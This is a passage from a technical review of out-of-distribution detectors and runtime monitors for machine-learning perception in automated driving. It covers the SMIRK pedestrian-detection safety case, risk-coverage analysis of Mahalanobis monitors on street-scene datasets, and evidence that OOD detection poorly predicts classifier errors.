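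For objects less than 10 metres away, the reconstruction errors of cylinders and people overlapped so much that the developers switched off the OOD detector at that range. They attributed the overlap to a shortage of close-up images in the training data.

Bouman and Heskes (2025) question the basic assumption in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*. They show that an autoencoder can copy inputs perfectly even when they lie far from all its training data, and they warn about safety-critical uses. The simplest case is a linear autoencoder, which can only learn a line or a plane through the data. Suppose the training data are points on the line y = x between 0 and 1. The autoencoder learns to move every point to the nearest place on that line. It then copies the point (100, 100) without error, while (0.5, 0.7), right beside the training data, gets an error of 0.01. Bouman and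 Heskes found related failures in non-linear autoencoders, on both tables of data and real images. According to *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026), researchers still do not understand well enough when such detectors are reliable. SMIRK's good results with a handful of geometric shapes are therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a deer or a roadside post.

### The test images

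All the images come from the commercial simulator ESI Pro-SiVIC. The developers took eight human figures from its catalogue and ran each through 616 scenarios, varying the figure's speed, direction and distance while the car stood still. They also ran five shapes through 20 scenarios each. The camera took ten images a second.

They then divided the figures between the datasets so that the network would be tested on people who were not in its training data. The development data contain two men, a woman and the cylinder. The internal test data contain another man and woman, a sphere and a cone. They kept back a woman in business clothes, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid for the verification data. Engineers from a company that had no part in developing the model ran the verification.

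This design is sound, and stricter than shuffling all the images together, which would have put near-copies of the training images into the test. But it tests only a few kinds of novelty. Every scene has the same road and fields, with little change except the clouds, and only scripted objects appear. Borg and colleagues say that a particular weakness of simulated data is the poor variety of "negative examples", meaning things that are not pedestrians.

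### What the OOD detector gained and lost

The verification data contain 208,884 images, 97% of which show a pedestrian. The table gives the results with and without the OOD detector. The first two rows are percentages of all images in the distance range, some of which show no pedestrian, so a perfect detector would score a little under 100% in the first row.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With OOD detector |
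|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as specified, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network also has to locate people to within 50 cm, and its largest error was 12.8 cm. In the simulated drives it had to process ten images a second, and the slowest image took 52 milliseconds, about half the time available. This is more timing evidence than most OOD papers report, but it doesn't prove the worst-case time on a car's own computer.

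With the OOD detector, SMIRK fails one of its specified requirements (last row of the table), although Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets them all. The specification allows SMIRK to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of five-image runs, but Borg and colleagues apply a limit of 3% when they report the results. With the detector, SMIRK missed a pedestrian more than once in 2.3% of runs, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. The network alone meets both.

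SMIRK needed the OOD detector to meet its limit on false detections. Within 80 metres, the detector reduced them from 330 to 23, and it rejected every shape that the network had mistaken for a person. The remaining 23 were real people, so braking would have been right, but they counted as false detections because the predicted box's overlap with the true box was less than half of the area the two covered together.

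The false detection rate for the network alone is misleadingly low, because few test images contain anything that could fool it. Subtracting the scenarios with people from the total leaves only about 700 images of shapes within 80 metres. The network mistook 306 of these for pedestrians, which is more than 40% of them but only about 0.2% of all 158,066 images. The same network would have a far higher rate of false detections in a car that passes many roadside objects and few pedestrians.

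The OOD detector caused 2,762 additional misses within 80 metres, about nine for each false detection it removed. In the terms used earlier, its safety gain was about 0.002 and its availability cost about 0.017. Every correct output lost here is a pedestrian for whom the car would not brake. The additional misses were very unevenly distributed. The last four rows of the table below cover all distances.

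| Pedestrian images | Misses, network alone | Misses, with OOD detector |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer than 50 m | 165 | 2,927 |
| 50 to 80 m | 45 | 45 |
| Man | 54 | 2,600 |
| Woman | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Person partly outside the picture | 165 | 226 |

The child accounts for most of the misses by the network alone, but nearly all of these occur at more than 80 metres, where a child covers only a few pixels and SMIRK has no target to meet. The construction worker, the only man in the verification data, accounts for 92% of the misses that the OOD detector added, likely because nobody in the training data is dressed for road work. He arguably did look unusual, but the network recognised him almost perfectly, so the OOD detector turned thousands of correct outputs into misses by rejecting him.

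Borg and colleagues identified children as the most troublesome group and showed that SMIRK still met its targets for them, missing 0.81% within 50 metres. SMIRK would probably have failed a similar check for the worker. All of the additional misses for him were within 50 metres. If he appears in a third of the images at that range, as the design of the scenarios implies, SMIRK missed him in about 8% of them, above the 7% limit. SMIRK is also required to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance.

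The internal test did not reveal this. On its two figures, a man and a woman in casual and business casual clothes, the OOD detector removed 431 false detections within 80 metres and added only 20 misses, so that test alone would have suggested the detector had almost no downside. The rate of added misses depended on which figure was in front of the camera, and eight figures are too few to estimate that rate for the public.

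### The simulated drives

For the system tests, the developers ran the whole brake in a moving simulated car. They defined 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, position, speed and direction, and selected 25 meant to cover every pair of settings, such as a child and a fast car. They added 13 drives with shapes in place of the pedestrian. In all 38 drives, the car would hit the person or shape unless it braked. They then repeated the drives with the numerical settings randomly changed by up to 10%.

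SMIRK braked in all 25 drives with pedestrians, at the first image after the radar's four-second warning, and avoided a collision in 23. In one collision, the car was travelling at 11 m/s towards a pedestrian who was 15 metres ahead and moving towards it, and it had slowed to 3.1 m/s on impact. In the other, a pedestrian ran from 20 metres away towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car had barely slowed on impact. The second result is puzzling because the car and pedestrian were about a second from meeting, and at the braking rate Gauerhof and colleagues assumed, a car would lose more than 5 m/s in that time.

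Both collisions count as passes because the test only required SMIRK to start braking. This is defensible for the learned component, which recognised the person immediately both times, but it means that SMIRK can pass every test and still hit people. The number of drives is also small, so even if the 50 with pedestrians had been a random sample of encounters, 50 passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. The construction worker appears in only four of the original 25 drives, and SMIRK braked for him each time, so these drives did not reproduce the weakness found with the verification images.

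In the drives with shapes, SMIRK never braked. Borg and colleagues credit the safety cage.

The developers did not repeat these drives with the OOD detector switched off, so they did not measure its effect on collisions. The detector can only withhold braking, and SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian drives, so the detector had no effect on collisions in those drives. In the drives with shapes, it probably prevented some ghost braking, given how often the network mistook shapes for people in still images, but the number of drives in which it did so is unknown.

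Even repeating the simulation without the OOD detector could not have shown that the detector prevents collisions. Ghost braking is dangerous mainly because another vehicle may run into the back of the car, and SMIRK's ODD contains no other vehicles. The simulation can therefore include the harm the detector may cause, a failure to brake for a pedestrian, but not its safety benefit. The comparison on single images does isolate the detector's effect. Estimating accidents from those results would require knowing how often such a car meets pedestrians and roadside objects, how many rejections involve the same person, and how often the driver brakes in time.

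### The scope of the claim

The paper's title is stronger than its conclusion, which is that there is enough evidence to call the ML in SMIRK safe within its ODD. The evidence supports this conclusion well for the network's ability to find simulated people in good weather. It is less convincing for the complete component, because of the 1% limit on repeated misses and the results for the construction worker.

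Borg and colleagues state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and that they have not systematically analysed which parts of the safety case would apply to one. They expect the requirements to carry over and the work on data and deployment to change the most. They gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and every shape the same simple spherical signature, and they acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results of the drives. In earlier work, some of them ran very similar tests in two simulators and got considerably different results. SMIRK also works alone, whereas a modern car has several assistance systems that share sensors and brakes.

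RISE explains in the project's code repository that the safety case covers only the problems that ML introduces. The case assumes that the developers' organisation complies with ISO 26262 in every other respect, and it offers no assurance for external software tools.

Real development would also bring institutional difficulties that SMIRK's developers met on a small scale. The industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, and the project removed most of the record of which partner contributed what. The researchers accept that this weakens the validity of their work. A company defending a safety case to a regulator could hardly remove that record, since the regulator would want to know who did the testing and how independent they were.

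Paterson and colleagues, who developed AMLAS, the method SMIRK followed, cited SMIRK in 2025 as an independent application that gives impartial evidence of the method's benefits and limitations. They listed three open questions: how to define precise metrics for safety requirements, how to justify the criteria for data in terms of safety, and how to monitor whether the requirements and evidence stay valid in use. On the third, they distinguished between checking a component's performance while it runs and reviewing, over a longer period, whether the requirements still fit. In one medical application of AMLAS, such a review found hazards that the original analysis had not identified. SMIRK has no such review. Its safety case relies on the safety cage for monitoring, and the cage does not record which pedestrians the network misses or whether the detections it rejects were real people.

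## Street-scene labelling: lower risk in exchange for lower coverage

SMIRK's developers tested their OOD detector on simulated people and a few shapes, with a single threshold. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2023) used photographs of real streets and varied the threshold. It studied semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image as, for example, road, car or person.

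They took three networks already trained on Cityscapes, a public set of labelled street images, mostly from German cities. The networks were PSPNet and two versions of DeepLab v3+, one built on ResNet and the other on the smaller MobileNet. They ran all three on new Cityscapes images and three other driving datasets. They rejected a pixel's label if the network's output for that pixel was too unlike its usual output for that label.

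### The Mahalanobis distance

For each pixel, the network produces 19 scores, one per class, and the highest score decides the label. For each class, Henriksson and colleagues collected the scores of up to a million correctly labelled training pixels. They calculated the average score vector μ and the covariance matrix S, which records how much each score varies and which scores rise and fall together. For a new pixel with scores o, the Mahalanobis distance is

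d(o) = √[(o − μ) S⁻¹ (o − μ)ᵀ]

where μ and S belong to the class the network has chosen.

An invented example with two features shows the effect of S. Suppose that among correctly labelled road pixels each feature has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the two usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.8. The pixels (6, 6) and (6, 4) are both at a straight-line distance of 1.41 from the average. The Mahalanobis distance is √[(1 + 1 − 1.6)/0.36] = 1.05 for (6, 6) and √[(1 + 1 + 1.6)/0.36] = 3.16 for (6, 4). The second distance is three times the first because (6, 4) has one high feature and one low feature, which is rare among these road pixels.

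### Risk and coverage

Coverage is the share of pixels whose labels the monitor accepts. Risk is the error among those accepted pixels, which Henriksson and colleagues measured as 1 minus the intersection over union (IoU). For one class, the IoU is the number of correctly labelled pixels divided by the number that either the network or the human annotator assigned to the class. If a network finds 80 of 100 person pixels and wrongly labels 20 others as a person, the IoU is 80/120 and the risk is 33%. In an image of 10,000 pixels, the 20 missed pixels and 20 wrongly labelled ones make up only 0.4%, so the risk can be much higher than the share of pixels that are wrong.

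Tightening the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if large distances tend to go with errors. Plotting risk against coverage at every threshold gives a risk-coverage curve. Some of the rejected labels are correct, and losing them reduces availability.

In the thesis, Henriksson gives such a curve for PSPNet on its training images. Rejecting about a quarter of the pixels halves the risk, from 12% to 6%. Reducing it to 5% requires rejecting roughly another 13% of the pixels. Each further percentage point requires rejecting more pixels than the last, even on images the network was trained on.

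### Familiar and unfamiliar streets

The table shows how much coverage remained when the researchers required a risk of at most 15%. The second column gives the range of risk without rejection across the three networks.

| Test images | Risk before rejection | Coverage left: PSPNet | Coverage left: DeepLab (ResNet) | Coverage left: DeepLab (MobileNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation, Germany (500) | 18–20% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 98.2% |
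| KITTI-360 training set, Karlsruhe (49,004) | 24–28% | 94.6% | 98.3% | 62.2% |
| KITTI-360 validation set, Karlsruhe (12,276) | 25–29% | 86.2% | 93.5% | 46.4% |
| A2D2, south-east Germany (41,277) | 31–47% | Under 1% | 42.7% | Under 1% |
| BDD100K, United States (3,281) | 43–53% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| BDD100K, Israel (362) | 43–58% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

On new Cityscapes images, reaching 15% cost less than 2% of the pixels. In Karlsruhe it cost the ResNet version of DeepLab 2% to 7%, but the MobileNet version lost more than half of the validation pixels. On BDD100K it cost almost the entire image. Even the best network there could keep half of its pixels only at a risk of 28.6%. On A2D2, the same network kept half at 15.24%, just above the limit. (These costs are approximate, because the researchers averaged the curves over single images.)

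Henriksson and colleagues conclude that rejection can drastically reduce risk even on unseen datasets. This fairly describes the Karlsruhe results, but on the less familiar datasets, a monitor that rejects 99% of the pixels leaves almost none of the network's output to use.

The distance also distinguished correct labels from wrong ones less well on BDD100K than on the Cityscapes validation images. Its AUROC (0.5 is equivalent to guessing) was 0.88 or 0.89 on Cityscapes but between 0.54 and 0.73 on BDD100K. The monitor was therefore least informative where the networks made the most errors. With PSPNet, tightening the threshold raised the risk on several datasets because the monitor was removing correct labels.

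Unfamiliar streets are only part of the explanation. Some BDD100K cameras do not point straight ahead. A2D2 divides some classes more finely, for instance separating cobbled from normal streets. The researchers did not merge these finer classes, so some apparent errors may be differences in labelling. KITTI-360 follows the Cityscapes labelling style, which probably helped the networks on that dataset.

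The results also make the method look better than it would in use, because the researchers tried 60 thresholds for each image, between that image's smallest and largest distance. They acknowledge that a car could not do this while driving and that the results show the monitor's best-case performance.

### From a curve to a requirement

A safety engineer could start with the highest acceptable risk, find the coverage at that risk, and check whether the rest of the car can work with it. Henriksson and colleagues tried this with two assumed requirements, risk of at most 15% and coverage of at least 50%. All three networks passed on Cityscapes, and all but the MobileNet version passed on both KITTI-360 sets. None passed on A2D2 or BDD100K. The researchers propose using the network's performance to define which datasets are in-distribution, so that a dataset counts if some threshold meets both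 requirements.

In a stricter case from the thesis, PSPNet fails a requirement for 95% IoU without a monitor, but meets it on its training images once the monitor rejects 38% of the pixels. No monitor threshold would be strict enough to meet a 98% requirement, so the engineers would have to relax the requirement, train the network further or narrow the operational design domain. Henriksson also suggests a requirement on sequences of ten frames, but could not test it because the datasets lacked labels for enough consecutive frames.

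Deriving the risk limit from a vehicle-level safety requirement is much harder, because pixels differ in importance. A Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels, and a distant pedestrian 60 pixels tall and 25 wide fills at most 1,500 (0.07%). The monitor could reject all of those pixels and coverage would still be 99.9%. Averaging the risk over classes keeps the road and sky from dominating the result, but a nearby pedestrian of 400 by 150 pixels still counts as much as 40 distant ones. The limit would have to apply separately to the regions and objects that matter for braking, like the limit Gauerhof and colleagues set on missed pedestrians at 50 metres.

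The car also has to handle the rejected pixels. If it treats them as free road, it may hit whatever is there. If it treats them as obstacles, it may brake for shadows, and at 50% coverage it would hardly move. Henriksson and colleagues note that rejecting a label does not remove the risk and that the car should proceed with caution. How much caution is enough depends on the car's speed, its other sensors and where the rejected pixels are, none of which appear in the curve.

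### What newer driving benchmarks add

The Cityscapes experiment dates from 2023, and detectors have improved since. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) used a large pretrained vision model to describe each image, then estimated how likely that description would be for a Cityscapes training image. The best versions distinguished Indian street scenes from German ones almost perfectly.

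They then used one of these detectors to reject whole images from the Indian dataset, keeping only the most familiar. For a DeepLab network trained on Cityscapes, the risk was 56.4% on all the images, 55.3% on the most familiar three quarters, 53.1% on the top half and 50.6% on the top quarter. Rejecting three images in four lowered the risk by less than six percentage points. The detector was excellent at recognising images from a different dataset but much less useful for choosing which of those images the network could label well.

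*ClimaOoD* (2025) points out that many benchmarks for unusual objects on roads are small or contain mostly clear weather. For *DriveOSS* (2026), Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues recorded 52 real scenes with cameras and lidar, a laser scanner that measures the surroundings as a cloud of points. The scenes include night, rain and snow, with objects such as ladders, boxes and chairs on or beside the road. The researchers chose a threshold that caught 95% of the unusual points in validation scenes and kept it for the test scenes, as a car's developers would have to do.

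The best method had an AUROC of 0.917, but its mean IoU for the known classes fell from 41.0% to 23.0% with the monitor on. This mean IoU counts a rejected ordinary point as an error, whereas the risk in the 2023 experiment excludes rejected pixels. The IoU for the unusual objects was only 1.1%.

A method can have a high AUROC and such a low IoU because unusual points are rare. Each test scan contains about 300 of them. When set to catch 95% of these, the best method also wrongly flags about a third of the ordinary points. In a scan of 100,000 points, it would flag about 285 unusual points and about 33,000 ordinary ones.

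The choice of pixels to score can hide this problem. In *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that uses the Mahalanobis distance with two features per class, the network's score for the class and the distance to the most similar stored example. On photographs of small obstacles, its average precision was 87.5% when they scored only the road and pavement, as the benchmark normally does. It was 0.2% on the full image, because the detector raised so many false alarms elsewhere. A car could ignore everything off the road only if it had a reliable way to find the road.

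De Martino and colleagues also provide some of the timing evidence that the York review found lacking. A version for small on-board computers processed 75 images a second, three times their target. This is an average speed, not a worst case, and they measured it at a much lower resolution than they used for the 87.5% result.

### New evidence after retraining

A risk-coverage curve describes one network paired with one monitor. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) studied how changing the network affects the monitor. Extending their 2019 work, they trained four networks to classify small pictures into ten classes and saved a copy of each after every tenth pass through the training data. They tested three OOD detectors on every copy, using other photographs, house numbers and random noise as the unusual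 inputs.

More accurate networks generally had better OOD detection, but there were large exceptions. Among networks whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, the AUROC varied by as much as 10% on the photographs and 20% on the house numbers. Poor tuning cannot fully explain this variation, because the results also varied for a detector with no settings to tune. Some of the variation may come from differences between the four network designs, so retraining a single design could produce less variation.

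On the most accurate copy of one network, VGG16, two of the detectors had an AUROC of about 0.06 on random noise, which means they nearly always rated noise as more ordinary than real pictures. They did not have this problem on earlier, less accurate copies. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the copy on which these detectors failed.

After retraining, a team has to test the monitor again on held-out unusual images, even if the network's accuracy has hardly changed. Henriksson adds that any tuning of the detector must be repeated for each new version of the network. For the Mahalanobis monitor, the team would also have to recalculate the averages and covariances, because the existing ones come from the old network's scores. Training the same design several times would show how much the monitor's performance varies by chance. Henriksson considers the thesis's experiments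 too few for general conclusions and recommends testing on a large fleet of vehicles.

The labels need checking too. *RALC* (Yin, 2026) took networks trained on Cityscapes and fine-tuned them for bad weather and darkness. One of them then mislabelled about 10,800 more pixels per ordinary daytime image, counting images that improved as zero. Yin's limit was about 9,700 pixels, or 1% of the image.

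Yin's remedy is to adopt the new network's labels for only some of the pixels where the old and new networks disagree, starting with those where confidence has risen most. Each changed label can add at most one error, so the harm cannot exceed the number of changes. The method adds this number to the harm measured on n labelled calibration images, and the total must not exceed n + 1 times the limit per image. With ten calibration images, the maximum total is about 107,000 pixels, so at most 12% of a new image can change. Under this rule, the network that had exceeded the limit kept 2.8 of its 5.1 percentage points of improvement in bad conditions, and its additional errors on ordinary images fell to about a third of the limit.

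The method guarantees that the average number of additional errors stays within the limit, though individual images can exceed it. The guarantee holds only if the team finalises both networks and the selection rule before drawing the calibration images, and only for images from the same distribution as those. It therefore covers ordinary daytime driving but not unusual inputs, and it does not show whether an OOD detector still works with the new network.

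## Image classifiers: do unusual inputs and wrong outputs coincide?

In the street-scene experiments, detectors that recognised unfamiliar images well were often poor at finding the images a network would label wrongly. Image classifiers make it simpler to test whether wrong outputs come from unusual inputs, because a classifier gives each picture one label from a fixed list, and that label is either right or wrong.

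Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, the group that proposed safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost, made this check on a large scale in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022). They argue that the purpose of a runtime monitor is to reject wrong outputs, and that OOD detection is only a proxy for this.

### What a perfect OOD detector would catch

The researchers used two network designs, DenseNet and ResNet, and three sets of small pictures: CIFAR-10 (ten classes, such as cats and trucks), CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and SVHN (house numbers). They paired each set with nine sets of unusual, or out-of-distribution (OOD), pictures. Three showed things the network had no label for. Three contained ordinary test pictures that the researchers had brightened, blurred or pixelated. The other three contained adversarial pictures, with tiny changes designed to make the network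 fail. This gave 27 OOD datasets, and using both network designs with each gave 54 scenarios.

The main test simulated a perfect OOD detector, one that rejects every unusual picture and accepts every ordinary one. The researchers could do this because they knew which set each picture came from. They then scored the detector on the network's errors, using recall and precision. Recall is the share of wrong outputs that the detector rejects, and precision is the share of rejected outputs that were wrong.

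For pictures of new classes, precision was always 1, because the networks had no correct label for them. Median recall was below 0.93, so a perfect OOD detector missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of these 18 scenarios. Recall was lower still for altered and adversarial pictures, though Guérin and colleagues report these results only in a plot, without exact values. Precision was also considerably lower, because the networks labelled many of these pictures correctly.

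The recall depends heavily on how many unusual pictures the test contains. Let q be the share of unusual inputs, u the network's error rate on them, and e its error rate on ordinary inputs. For a perfect OOD detector,

recall = q × u / [q × u + (1 − q) × e]

precision = u

With new classes, u is 1. Suppose the network is wrong on 7% of ordinary pictures, which is about right for the CIFAR-10 networks. If half of all pictures show new classes, the perfect detector catches 93% of the errors. If only 1% do, it catches 13%, because nearly all the errors now occur on ordinary pictures. A car that seldom meets anything new is closer to the second case, so benchmarks with many unusual pictures make OOD detection look more protective than it would be on the road. (The few errors it does catch could still be the most dangerous ones.)

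### Brightness has no natural cut-off

The simulated detector also relied on a clear division the researchers had drawn between ordinary and unusual pictures. To show how arbitrary such a division can be, they brightened the CIFAR-10 test pictures in steps and measured a ResNet's accuracy at each step. The last two columns of the table show the results of the formulas above for an equal mix of original and brightened pictures.

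| Brightness factor | Network's accuracy | Precision of a perfect OOD detector | Recall of a perfect OOD detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0.937 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.804 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.552 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.379 | 0.62 | 0.91 |

Accuracy falls steadily, and there is no clear point at which the pictures become unusual, so developers have to choose a threshold. If they set it at a factor of 2, a perfect detector discards four correct labels for every wrong one. If they set it at 4, the detector accepts the pictures at factor 3, and the network mislabels almost half of those.

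Even the original test images are not clearly "in-distribution". Guérin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a new image almost never lies between the training images in the mathematical sense, so a network has to extrapolate even on an ordinary test. Asking people to pick out the strange images does not solve this problem, because images that are difficult for people are not necessarily difficult for a network.

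They suggest an unambiguous definition, under which a set of images is OOD if the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. Henriksson and colleagues proposed much the same for street-scene datasets. Such a definition could help engineers notice that performance has dropped over a month of driving, if they have labels for the images. A monitor cannot use it to accept or reject individual images, because it applies only to sets.

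### Softmax and energy scores

A real monitor has to work from a score, and two of the most common scores use only the classifier's final output. For each class k, the network produces a number z_k, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of these, the probability of the label that the network has chosen. The energy score is log Σ exp(z_j), taken over all classes. In both cases a low score leads to rejection. (Some researchers reverse the sign of the energy score.)

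MSP depends only on the differences between the logits, while the energy score also depends on their overall level. The table gives invented logits for a network that distinguishes cats, dogs and trucks.

| Picture | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear cat | 5, 1, 0 | 0.976 | 5.02 |
| An unfamiliar object | 2, −2, −3 | 0.976 | 2.02 |
| An animal that could be a cat or a dog | 5, 5, 0 | 0.498 | 5.70 |

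The MSP score is the same for the unfamiliar object and the clear cat, whereas the energy score is much lower for the object. But the energy score is highest for the ambiguous animal, which the network has about an even chance of getting wrong. In this example, the energy score is better than MSP at finding the unusual input but worse at finding the probable error.

### Choosing a monitor by the errors it finds

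Guérin and colleagues tested whether such differences affect the choice of monitor. They compared MSP and the energy score, each with and without ReAct, which clips very high values inside the network before calculating the score. They also tested two monitors based on the network's internal features, the Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box. Outside-the-Box finds the smallest boxes that contain the features of the training pictures and rejects anything outside them.

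The experiment compared every pair of monitors across the 54 scenarios, once on detecting unusual pictures and once on detecting errors. The two comparisons gave different results. For instance, Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way on unusual pictures. Developers who choose a monitor by its results on unusual pictures may therefore choose the wrong one. The experiment doesn't show how much worse that choice would be, partly because each monitor that needed a threshold was given the threshold that produced its best F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Developers could not know that threshold in advance.

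Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, made a similar criticism at about the same time. They pointed out that most OOD researchers say they want to detect a classifier's failures, but test whether their methods detect a change of dataset. When they compared methods from several research fields on actual failures, plain MSP performed best overall.

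MSP is still hard to outperform. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared 20 detectors on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The 77 test conditions included blur, fog, artistic renditions of objects and natural photographs that classifiers often mislabel. Every picture belonged to one of the networks' training classes, so the test measured detection of errors, not of new classes. The table shows the AUROC for distinguishing wrong labels from right ones on three of the networks.

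| Detector | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Energy score | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

Shin and Kim's own method, CANARY, measures how far a picture's features lie from those of training pictures in the predicted class. It uses only the part of the features that adds information beyond MSP, and combines the result with MSP. CANARY improved the AUROC by less than one percentage point on each of these networks. Shin and Kim acknowledge that it cannot detect an error when a picture looks typical of the wrong class.

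The Mahalanobis distance did worse than guessing on one network and fairly well on the other two. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found that performance at OOD detection also depends on the model. Across 56 models, the particular pairing of model and detection method accounted for more than 20% of the variation in performance. A monitor's good result on one network is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on another.

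### Training a monitor only on correct examples

Guérin and colleagues also found that developers can easily improve a monitor by building it only from the training pictures that the network classifies correctly. Developers normally use all the training pictures, including the few that the network gets wrong. Suppose that one feature lies between 2 and 5 for every cat the network recognises, but is 9 for a single cat that it mistakes for a frog. If the box has to include that cat, it stretches to 9, and the monitor will accept many strange pictures with values between 5 and 9.

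The ResNet misclassified only 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, but these pictures often lay far from the rest of their class. Removing them raised the average recall of a simple version of Outside-the-Box from 0.75 to 0.77 across the 54 scenarios. Average precision stayed at 0.68, though a statistical test detected a slight decline. The gain in recall was small but consistent, and removing the pictures takes almost no extra work. This was tested only on Outside-the-Box, because that monitor needs no threshold. Dario and colleagues later used the same technique for a monitor of runway detection, and CANARY also stores only correctly classified examples.

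### Can the usual scores recognise the unusual?

The perfect-detector test shows that recognising every unusual input would not be enough. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual methods cannot reliably recognise them anyway. Feature-based methods measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data, and uncertainty-based methods, such as MSP, measure how unsure the network is about which label to choose. Neither measurement determines whether the input comes from a different distribution.

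Their clearest example is a network trained to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features almost completely overlapped with those of the cats, because the network had never needed to learn what distinguishes the two. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the ordinary pictures with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. In a similar test, a network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it had for real trucks.

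A three-class network is easy to fault, so Li and colleagues also examined four networks trained on ImageNet to see whether the networks' features contained enough information to identify unusual images. For each network, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned from labelled examples of both ordinary and unusual images. Developers of a real monitor would not have the unusual examples. Even with this advantage, the oracle could not cleanly separate the two groups on the harder datasets. In a later test with larger networks, including one pretrained on internet-scale data, the best oracle's AUROC was still more than five percentage points below perfect on images of objects outside ImageNet's classes.

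Li and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they call this shortfall irreducible. Their oracle can only draw a flat boundary through the features, and a more flexible one might do better. The experiment still shows that the difficulty comes partly from what the network has learned, so a better scoring formula may not remove it.

Even when the features contain the information, developers still have to know which ones to use. Choosing the best subset for a particular set of unusual images raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But tuning a monitor on one kind of unusual input can make it worse at detecting another. The subset that helped most with objects outside ImageNet's classes made the method worse at detecting close-ups of textures and photographs of wildlife.

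Uncertainty-based methods failed in two ways. The networks had low confidence in their labels for some ordinary ImageNet photographs because those photographs show several objects. They also had as much confidence in their labels for pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of their classes, as in their labels for ordinary photographs. Across 14 networks and three datasets of unusual images, a maximum softmax probability (MSP) threshold that accepted 95% of the ordinary images also accepted an average of 66.5% of the unusual ones.

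These two failures matter differently for safety. When a network's confidence is split between labels, its output is more likely to be wrong, so a monitor may be right to reject it even if the photograph is ordinary. Rejecting such photographs is a fault in an OOD detector but can be a strength in an error detector, which helps explain why MSP does well in tests like Shin and Kim's. Accepting a confident label for a striped texture is a fault in both, since the output is wrong and the score gives no warning.

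Li and colleagues went on to test several common remedies:

- Training a network to be unsure about a collection of unusual images improved detection on most test sets. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered or differently collected pictures of familiar things, which a car would need to handle.
- Adding an "anything else" class worked only for things that resembled the examples. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", then placed bottles and cans in the extra class but not hamsters and mice.
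- Larger networks with more training data did better, but progress on the hardest dataset was very slow.

Modelling the training data directly does not depend on what a classifier happens to learn, but it cannot separate unusual inputs from ordinary ones that are equally rare. In a simple calculation based on one of their examples, ordinary inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unusual inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −2 and 2 are equally rare among ordinary inputs, so a detector based only on the ordinary curve treats them alike. But 2 is about seven times more common among unusual inputs than among ordinary ones, while −2 is about 400 times less common. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of the unusual inputs, which developers lack.

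Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) write in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that OOD detection works reasonably well in practice, although earlier theory suggested that it often cannot be learned. They show that several of these negative results become positive if the amount of data needed can vary from case to case. This counters the idea that OOD detection is impossible in general, but it does little to help a classifier that has never learned to tell dogs from cats. Developers would also still have to work out which case applies to their system.

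### Rejecting an input as a precaution

Defenders of OOD detection can argue that a monitor can be useful without predicting errors. When a car encounters something quite unlike its test data, nobody knows the network's error rate or has the correct label to check the output against. Rejecting the input is then a precaution, as when an engineer refuses to load a bridge beyond its tested limit without predicting that it will collapse.

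Dario and colleagues, who include Guérin, see a use for OOD monitoring for similar reasons. They treat inputs unlike the training data as potential threats, to be rejected before the network processes them. But they use the term "OOD monitoring" only for monitors that examine the input itself, for example its brightness. They classify the Mahalanobis distance, MSP and the energy score as monitors of model error, because an unusual value inside the network may come either from an unusual input or from the network processing an ordinary one incorrectly.

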